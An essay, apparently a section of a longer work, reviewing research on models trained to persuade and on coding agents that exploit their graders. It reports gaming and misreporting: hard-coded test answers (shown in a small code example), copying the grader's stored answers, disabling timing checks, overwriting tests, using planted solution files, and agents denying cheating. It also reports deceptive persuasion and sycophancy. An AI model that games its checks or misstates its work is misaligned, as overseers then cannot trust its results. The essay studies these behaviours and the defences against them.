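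An audit of this kind could have warned Facebook in 2017 only if it had used a version of the model that scored posts by expected comments and reshares, with vectors that distinguished provocative posts from informative ones. Someone would also have had to decide which kind Facebook wanted, because the model measures exposure and has no term for whether a post is true or helps its readers.

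## Language models trained to win an audience

Hron and colleagues' simulated creators chose lists of numbers, but a language model can write actual posts, and researchers can then train it on the ones an audience prefers. This puts the model in roughly the position of a creator who keeps doing whatever got likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way on three tasks: selling products, winning votes and getting likes on social media. They report that training made the models more persuasive but also more likely to write deceptive or inflammatory text.

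Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) explains that the name comes from Scott Alexander's essay on races to the bottom. The Spanish parties that felt trapped in negative campaigning would be an example of such a race.

### How the experiment worked

El and Zou trained two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, short campaign speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

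The prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The social media prompt, for instance, was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

The audience was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters from a dataset based on films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. The characters didn't see the source material, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail.

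The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. The model writes two messages about the same source, each after some written reasoning.
2. The 20 characters vote.
3. The researchers discard the losing message.
4. They train the model to make the winning message, and the reasoning that led to it, more likely.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. A vote shows only which pitch won, whereas a comment might reveal that a shopper liked the choice of colours.

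This is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. With one winner and one loser, the formula for advantages gives +1 and −1, so the usual method would also make the losing message less likely, which El and Zou's methods don't do. El and Zou also made a single pass through the training data, whereas RL normally keeps collecting new attempts from the updated model, which gives a rare trick more chances to spread. They leave standard RL methods for future work.

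A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misconduct. It looked for sales pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law, populist phrases such as "the system is broken", and posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. In speeches and posts, it also looked for "disinformation", which meant any number that wasn't in the source. That label overstates what the test measures, because the test would flag a correct statistic from the model's memory but miss an invented quotation with no number in it.

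### What the headline figures mean

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 7.5% boost in engagement means that the characters chose the trained model's post over the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. The increases in misconduct are relative to the starting rate, which was low. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79% (about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49), but more than 95% of the posts still had no invented numbers.

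The summary also pairs figures from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The table lists the figures from each run together.

| Task and problem | Model and method | Win rate | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
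| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

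The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is very weak evidence. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The whole rise comes from the remaining check, in which the untrained model happened to have a lower rate.

The 22.3% rise in election disinformation is about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. If the speeches are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

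The social media result for Qwen is much too large for that kind of chance to explain, and it hardly varied between checks. But it was the largest of several mixed results. El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across both audiences, both models and both training methods, disinformation on social media rose in three of the eight results and fell in five.

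The most consistent finding is that populist language rose in all eight cases. For Qwen and the first audience, it rose from about 27% of speeches to 30%. Misrepresentation in sales also rose in all eight, though from rates so low that a few pitches could account for most of the changes. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

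The grader adds some uncertainty. El and Zou compared its answers with human judgements on 20 examples for each question, half of them harmless. Agreement was good, except that the grader missed four of ten posts encouraging harmful behaviour. But ten harmless examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, which is higher than any rate of misrepresentation in the table. A constant false-alarm rate would make the relative changes look too small, but they would look too big if the trained models' livelier style caused more false alarms.

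### Where the extra votes came from

Flagged content can explain only part of the models' success. After text-feedback training, Llama's sales pitches beat an even split by 5.9 points, but only 0.3 more pitches in every 100 misrepresented the product. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points to flagged content. Some of the rest could have come from deception that the grader's narrow questions missed, but much of it probably came from better writing.

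El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. In 925 choices between pitches for 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated shoppers. But at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches was likely to be deceptive. The test is therefore decent evidence that people liked the model's writing, but it shows almost nothing about whether they liked its made-up claims. Participants also chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, without having to buy anything.

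El and Zou's examples suggest how the inventions might arise. When describing a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. One trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and the other said it was made of soft, flexible silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In another example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no figure, one trained version correctly gave 78, and the other gave 80.

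Changing 78 to 80 seems unlikely to win more likes. A simpler explanation is that specific posts do better than vague ones, so training encouraged the models to include more details, some of which were wrong. If so, the disinformation was a side effect of including more details, which is otherwise useful. El and Zou didn't report how many numbers the posts contained overall, which would help to test this.

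The experiments also didn't test a full race to the bottom. During training, each message competed only with another message by the same model. The Polish and Spanish parties, by contrast, said that a rival's attacks put pressure on everyone else. To test for this, researchers would have to train several models against each other over many rounds and see whether misconduct kept rising.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulated courtroom

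In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the experiment with standard RL. They trained Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror who stated the probability of a conviction after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

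Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a separate check could identify claims the model had made up. One case was the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who had killed a man during a ghost scare. The evidence did not support a claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

Before training, the models made up about one claim per trial when facing a stubborn juror, who began with a 10% belief in conviction. After 100 training steps, they made up more than six. Nearly every trial then contained false information, compared with 73% of trials when the smaller model had trained against a neutral juror. The models also made up more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

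This effect is far stronger than the one El and Zou found. The longer training probably contributed, and the task may have too, since a stubborn juror is harder to win over than someone choosing between two posts. The reward didn't distinguish between logical arguments and invented evidence, both of which were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models, outside the trial, whether the made-up claims were true. The longer a model had trained, the more of these claims it accepted, even though the ones produced late in training were easier to recognise as false. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deceit. But when the researchers also trained the models to recognise false claims, the models became almost perfect at it and still used about as many prohibited tactics.

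Instructions also became less effective during training. A prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misconduct at first, but the models went back to it as training continued. In some cases, a model listed the prohibited tactics in its reasoning and then used them in its argument. This fits El and Zou's results with prompts that instructed models to be truthful. If a model is instructed to be honest but rewarded only for persuasion, each update reinforces whatever persuaded the audience, whether or not it was honest.

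Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each prohibited tactic, the number of such tactics fell by more than half. The models still became more persuasive with training, but less than they would have without the penalty. Training them on clean examples from a stronger model before applying the penalty gave the best results. However, a single model both assigned the penalties and counted the remaining prohibited tactics, so some of the apparent improvement may come from tactics it no longer recognised.

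### Learning from real clicks

All of these audiences were simulated, and a simulated reader may not want what a real one does. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested this with records from Upworthy, a website that showed readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. Given two headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which it would click, Qwen3-8B picked the one readers clicked more often only 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. After training on the click records, the small Qwen model was right 86.5% of the time.

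The untrained Qwen model favoured headlines with question marks, which got fewer clicks. A writer that learned from such an audience would use more question marks and lose readers. El and Zou's audience was also a model only told to play a reader, so some of what their models learned may work only on that audience. The newsletter article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* makes a similar criticism of the small set of characters.

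Other researchers have used real clicks to train models to write. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes a model trained on Upworthy's tests. The training method, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of headlines and makes the one that got more clicks more likely relative to the other. The trained model used clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often, and its vocabulary shrank as it overused a few words. Sudhir calls this reward hacking.

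That is a striking increase, but Sudhir's slides don't give the starting rate. The source of the data may also matter. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) points out that Upworthy helped create the style now called clickbait, with its two-sentence headlines, unusual punctuation and emotional language. Training on headline tests from a more sober newspaper might have had a smaller effect. Also, clickbait phrases aren't necessarily false, so the result doesn't show that the model became less truthful.

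The training data also reflects luck. In one of Sudhir's examples, the winning headline had a 38% higher click rate, but the two got only 26 and 19 clicks from about 3,000 views each, so the difference could easily be chance. A model trained on such pairs is partly learning to imitate lucky results, like a creator who copies a hit video.

Sudhir's remedy is to have a language model suggest why one headline beat another, test the suggestions on other headlines and use the successful ones to guide training. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) describe these explanations as constraints that keep the model from learning patterns that won't last. According to Sudhir, the method kept the vocabulary varied, and human evaluators preferred the headlines.

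Meta has used RL on click data in a commercial product. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about seven million pairs of human-written Facebook ads that differed only in their text. The reward model learned to predict which ad would get more clicks, and its predictions were used to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The reward model was right only about 57% of the time on new pairs. Even so, in a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers in 2024, AdLlama raised the click-through rate to roughly 3.3%, from roughly 3.1% with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads.

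When Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama for too long, it began to write irrelevant or repetitive text that still scored well. They blame flaws in the reward model. To avoid the problem, they checked the text against a second reward model and human preferences, and stopped training before the quality fell.

Clickbait like Sudhir's headlines can win real clicks because it exploits readers, but real readers would presumably ignore repetitive nonsense, which exploits a program that predicts what they will do. Meta's test didn't measure whether the ads became less truthful. Advertisers also chose which versions to run, so they could reject a false claim about their own products.

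### Training on users' approval

A chatbot's users are also an audience, and their approval can be used as a reward in training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

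That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy, released the update anyway.

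A thumbs-up, like a five-star rating in YouTube's surveys, shows that someone was satisfied, but not whether the answer was good for them. The GPT-4o episode is valuable evidence because it involved a real product and real users. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Experiments can separate the causes, though mostly with simulated users. Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on users' feedback, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss this.

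El and Zou hope that real people would do better than simulated ones, because real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

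This weakens the idea that approval from real people would automatically keep a model honest. It doesn't show what training would do, because the researchers told the models which side to take. Participants also had less chance to catch a falsehood than they might over months of use. The truth did have one advantage, in the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Talking to the debunking model improved the posts a good deal, while talking to the other model had little effect.

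### How the models compare with human creators

Some of the models' writing resembles human clickbait. The invented claim about silicone is a mild version of the exaggerated claims in YouTube thumbnails. One of El and Zou's models turned a "defender of our Constitution" into someone fighting "the radical progressive left's assault". The European parties said Facebook's ranking had encouraged them to attack opponents in a similar way. Sudhir's model settled on a few successful phrases, as creators settle on a successful thumbnail style.

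The models in Wei and colleagues' trials also learned to ask for the reward directly, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". This would sound odd from a human prosecutor, but YouTubers routinely make similar requests when they ask viewers to like and subscribe.

AdLlama's repetitive text has no obvious human counterpart. A creator who published gibberish would stop when views fell, but AdLlama was scored by a fixed reward model whose training data had no examples of such text failing. Creators can be badly wrong about the algorithm they imagine they are writing for, but their audience eventually corrects at least the worst mistakes.

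The models in these experiments couldn't use many human tactics, such as choosing a more popular subject, padding a video to ten minutes or joining an engagement pod. Unlike the educational YouTubers, they also had no regular audience to lose, because El and Zou's characters voted on each pair of posts without remembering earlier ones.

The reward also ignored anything that happened after the audience made its choice. El and Zou's characters had nothing to click through to, and Sudhir and Meta rewarded clicks regardless of what readers thought of the page they opened. In this respect, the models learned under conditions like those on YouTube before 2012. Rewarding models for how long people stayed might reduce the clickbait, as YouTube hoped, but that time would be difficult to simulate. Jung and An gave models only the captions of two short videos and asked which one a user had watched for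 longer. An untrained Claude model was right 53.5% of the time and a trained Qwen model 55.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

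## AI agents that exploit their graders

The models in those experiments could raise their scores only by pleasing whoever read their text. A program usually grades a coding agent's work, and the agent can sometimes read, run or change that program.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that counts the days between two dates, and supplies three tests. The agent could work out the rules of the calendar, or it could write this:

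```python
def days_between(start, end):
    answers = {
        ("2026-01-01", "2026-02-01"): 31,
        ("2024-02-28", "2024-03-01"): 2,
        ("2026-03-01", "2026-12-25"): 299,
    }
    return answers[(start, end)]
```

The function passes all three tests and fails on all other pairs of dates, but the developer sees the same test report as for a working function. The agent may not have planned this from the start. It can run the tests as often as it likes and get results in seconds, whereas the creators who tested titles on YouTube waited at least 20 minutes for each decision. So an agent might first try to write a working function, fail the test that crosses a leap day, hard-code that one answer, and then do the same for the next failure. One extra test that the agent can't see would expose the hard-coded answers.

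### Early evidence from METR

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more ambitious exploits, mostly by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR is an independent group that tests AI models on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed for comparison, and returned it. o3's program also switched off a step that the scoring program needed for accurate timing, so the calculation appeared to finish almost instantly.

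How often o3 reward hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its task collections, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, another collection. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it every time. This may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

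The true rates were probably higher. The researchers looked for hacks by reading runs with suspiciously high scores and by asking another model to flag suspicious runs. Using both methods on runs by an older model, they found five cases in total, but only two of these were found by both methods.

METR also had people do its tasks and paid them more for higher scores, a rare case of people and models facing the same graders. It knew of only one person who had done anything like what o3 did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

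### Newer measurements

Searching through finished runs is slow and misses cases, so newer tests have built-in detection. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, which includes the task with the empty model file, detects exploits by applying fixed rules to its record of each run. Its main tasks cover data processing, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. In one, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. o3 found a file prepared for the grader that listed the answers, and copied them in two steps.

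Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had flagged and disagreed with the flag on three, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a folder's contents without using what it found.

Roth and colleagues planted exploits in 21 text games. They gave the models access to a small file system and hid things in it such as the solution or the game's faulty source code. Their version of Wordle, for example, completed any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. The researchers knew where every exploit was, so a program could detect its use. The twelve models' average rates of exploit use ranged from 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast).

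This method counted opening the solution file as a hack, but the instructions didn't forbid looking at files, so some of the models it counted as hacking may only have been curious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since extended the approach from games to realistic coding tasks.

A third way to detect hacking is to keep two scores. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small grid puzzles that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. All of them give the agent a visible score, and some also have a different, hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, a short route crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score but lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one.

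That gap is weak evidence of cheating. All four models tested took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. The prompts also described only the grid and the available moves, without any goal or rules. The models weren't told that any square was forbidden, so they could hardly have been ignoring the designer's wishes.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2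 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. In one example from Faisal, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from judging how clear the instructions were.

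### Why the rates are not comparable

| Test | Models | What counts as an exploit | Unit | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 13 | Any of six kinds of shortcut in the log | One step or one chain of tasks | 0% to 13.9% |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | 12 | Use of a planted exploit | Three games in a row | 8.5% to 28.5% |
| Text gridworlds | 4 | Visible score above hidden score | Points | No rate |
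| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 20 | Tampering, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | One run | 0.8% to 62.8% |

The rates in this table depend heavily on the test, so they don't show that agents became several times more dishonest during 2026. For example, o3's rate was 0.7% on HCAST, 11.8% on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, 16% in the text games, roughly 30% on RE-Bench and 100% on one RE-Bench task. The lowest and highest of these figures both come from METR, so differences between research groups' standards can't explain the whole range.

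The hacking rates also depend on the unit counted. In the text games, a series of three games counts as hacked if the model hacks in any of them, so a model that hacked in 10% of games, independently each time, would hack in 27% of series ($1 - 0.9^3$). The opportunities to hack also differ, since Roth and colleagues put an exploit in every game, while the other tests depend on what the agent happens to find.

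Comparisons between models within one test are more informative, but their results don't always agree. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two studies in which more capable models mostly cheated more and one in which they cheated less. The four tests in the table also don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The overview cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

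### Hard tasks and easy exploits

The results are more consistent on what makes hacking more common. Thaman created harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. The hacking rate rose for all 13 models. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though the second increase is small enough to be chance. Roth and colleagues found the same in their games, where models hacked more when they were allowed fewer guesses in Wordle.

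Models used the exploit less often when it was harder to carry out. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the solution file every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. Their behavior in the harder versions is therefore weak evidence that they were unwilling to cheat.

Thaman concludes that agents exploit the grader when that is simpler than doing the work. Pressure seems to matter less. Roth and colleagues told some models that their existence depended on winning, but this made little difference to how much the models hacked, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less when told this.

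The effect of hiding the grader is less clear. METR suspects that seeing the scoring code encouraged o3 to exploit it. But in Thaman's chains of tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. Both could be true, since scoring code shows an agent how to cheat, while a hidden check leaves it unsure whether honest work will pass. The fifth step also makes the whole job longer, though, which could have the same effect as making it harder.

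### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

Tests of finished models can't show directly where the behaviour came from. Thaman found more direct evidence by comparing two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, exploited 0.6% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to RL, exploited 13.9%. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in all four kinds of task.

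The comparison is good evidence that the later training matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. R1-Zero also didn't get the training on examples that V3 received, and those examples may have taught V3 to do what users ask. Among other developers' models, the ones that rely most on RL for reasoning also hack more than related models. Thaman acknowledges that these models differ in other ways, such as capability.

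Researchers can learn more by training a model themselves and watching hacking appear. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on 24,379 mathematics problems and left a loophole in the prompts. Within about 50 updates, the model's training score was close to 0.9, and it stayed high. Its true score, on problems without the loophole, rose to a peak of about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

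In Wu and Tang (2026), *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small models practised programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested their answers, though nobody suggested that they do so. Both models went through three phases:

1. For about ten updates, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the rewritten versions.
2. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
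3. After about 25 updates, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that merely printed a message. This nearly always passed, and soon dominated.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the model may have just picked up the common programming habit of writing tests alongside code. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for the third phase.

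The same experiment gives causal evidence that difficulty encourages hacking. When given easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models turned to hacking sooner. Agents in Thaman's benchmark also hacked more on hard tasks, but in this experiment models learned to hack in the first place because honest reward was scarce.

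Çağatan and Zhao also trained small Qwen models on their puzzles, including a boat race that awards points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Before training, the models had poor visible and hidden scores. Afterwards, the larger ones moved back and forth over a single arrow, earning about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones. Completing laps would have earned more of both, but the models never tried it, so RL had nothing better to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix the same problem in the supervisor puzzle. The models explored more at first, then settled on the forbidden shortcut.

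These experiments show that RL can make a model hack much more often, at least in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and in environments with an open loophole. But models can also learn to hack without RL. Rogero describes models trained without it to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. RL also doesn't always produce a model that hacks often, since OpenAI and Anthropic use it and their recent models have the lowest hacking rates in Gray Swan's test.

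### What models know about the grader

Agents often write out their reasoning, including about how a program will score them. Thaman found that models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits. In most of these cases, the model treated the exploit as ordinary efficiency. One agent saw a folder of metadata beside the logs and reasoned that checking it first would be "much more efficient". The agent that submitted made-up performance figures wrote that it should "prioritize producing a valid submission".

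The reasoning in the text games is sometimes more explicit. While playing Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-guess exploit because it broke the rules, then started looking for where the game stored the secret word.

A model can also work out that it is being tested. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

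A model may understand how its grader works without knowing that nobody wants it exploited. METR tested whether o3 knew this by showing it its own plan to cheat the timer and asking whether the plan matched the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably thought that what it had done was fine. The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the problem, but they don't show that it had considered the user's wishes before it acted, because a direct question may prompt a model to think about something it had ignored.

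Instructions are a better test, because they put the user's wishes in front of the model before it starts. METR added different sentences to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
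| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs each, even the difference between 70% and 95% could be chance. But o3 clearly kept planning to hack after being told not to, at least on this task. In the text games, forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models tested but didn't stop them completely.

Models differ in how they answer when later asked about their cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

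Two experiments examined more than models' outputs. Wu and Tang measured how closely their models' internal activity resembled the activity produced by sentences about taking shortcuts. A hacking attempt scored higher than an ordinary one about 97% of the time. Similar measures for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. For these small models, hacking may be more like taking a shortcut than deceiving someone.

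The other experiment, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, gave o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. Rogero reports that when the two conflicted, o3 favored what the grader would reward, and that this tendency grew stronger as training progressed. If that result holds for other models, RL may teach them to prefer whatever earns the score, in addition to teaching them particular tricks.

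### From one exploit to others

A model that learns to exploit one grader may also behave differently elsewhere. Thaman describes earlier work in which Taylor and colleagues trained models on many harmless examples of reward hacking. The models then hacked in new settings, and some gave harmful responses unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic studied reward hacking in the coding environments it uses to train its own models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it with RL on tasks where those hacks would work. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in casual conversation, but not in more complex tasks.

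The study shows that hacking can have consequences far beyond a misleading test score, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to hacking, because the researchers gave the model a head start on it.

They also found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other bad behaviour, although the model still learned to hack. One explanation is that a successful hack normally reinforces doing something the model has reason to think is wrong, whereas with permission the same hack reinforces following instructions.

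Researchers call this inoculation prompting. A model trained this way still learns how to hack, and Rogero cautions that nobody fully understands why the method works. Later research has found gaps in it, and the Anthropic researchers recommend combining it with other safeguards.

Hacking can spread without further training. In the text games, a model that had hacked once almost always did it again in later games, as long as it could remember the earlier ones. Agents also copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each using one of six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that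 had seen no cheat.

When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when the record said "rejected". An "accepted" label could look like permission, but that can't be the whole explanation for the copying. A rejection by an AI reviewer seems to have deterred agents more, since 34% cheated after one. In another of the experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

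### What restrains agents

The simplest protection is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited which files agents could read and made the automatic checks stricter. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8% compared with 83.2%), so they evidently hadn't needed the exploits to succeed. But closing some loopholes doesn't make an agent less likely to exploit the next one it finds, and Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler ones.

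Developers can also train against hacking directly. Penalizing detected hacks reduces hacking, but it can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Deng and colleagues instead trained their model briefly on clean examples, then allowed RL to change it only in similar directions. After two passes through the data, the model's true score was still above 0.5, whereas ordinary RL had reduced it to zero. They describe the work as preliminary, and the method requires clean examples of the task.

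The low rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that developers have found training methods that work fairly well, although the company's figures don't show which methods were responsible. A low rate on familiar tasks also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, so developers need to know what kind of training produces restraint that lasts in new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a test of its behaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. The model's own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though it had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas itself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training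 on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

The study measured misbehaviour in general, so it doesn't show that the same training would stop an agent from rewriting its tests. But it suggests why training on examples alone can fall short. A model that has learned the right response to each kind of case on a test resembles the function that contained the answers only for three pairs of dates.

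## Which creator patterns carry over to AI agents

Creators and AI agents both exploit the scores they are given, but they learn under very different conditions. Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed, and it can adapt only by using what it reads during a task.

| | Creator | Model in RL training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | A few uploads a week | Several attempts at each of thousands of tasks | As many tries as the task allows |
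| Feedback | Takes hours or days and depends heavily on luck | Follows every attempt and is consistent if a fixed program gives it | Takes seconds if the agent can run the tests, but is often absent |
| What changes | Beliefs and habits | The model's parameters | Only the text the agent has in view |
| Access to the measurement | Can influence viewers but not edit the counts | Depends on the sandbox | Depends on the user's system |
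| Cost of being caught | Lost income, a ban or, rarely, prison | A lower score, if the grader notices | Nothing during the task, though the developer may retrain the model |
| Other motives | Reputation, taste, conscience, tiredness | Tendencies from earlier training | The same tendencies, plus the user's instructions |
| Does the reward change? | Often, and without warning | Usually only when the developer changes it | From one task to the next |

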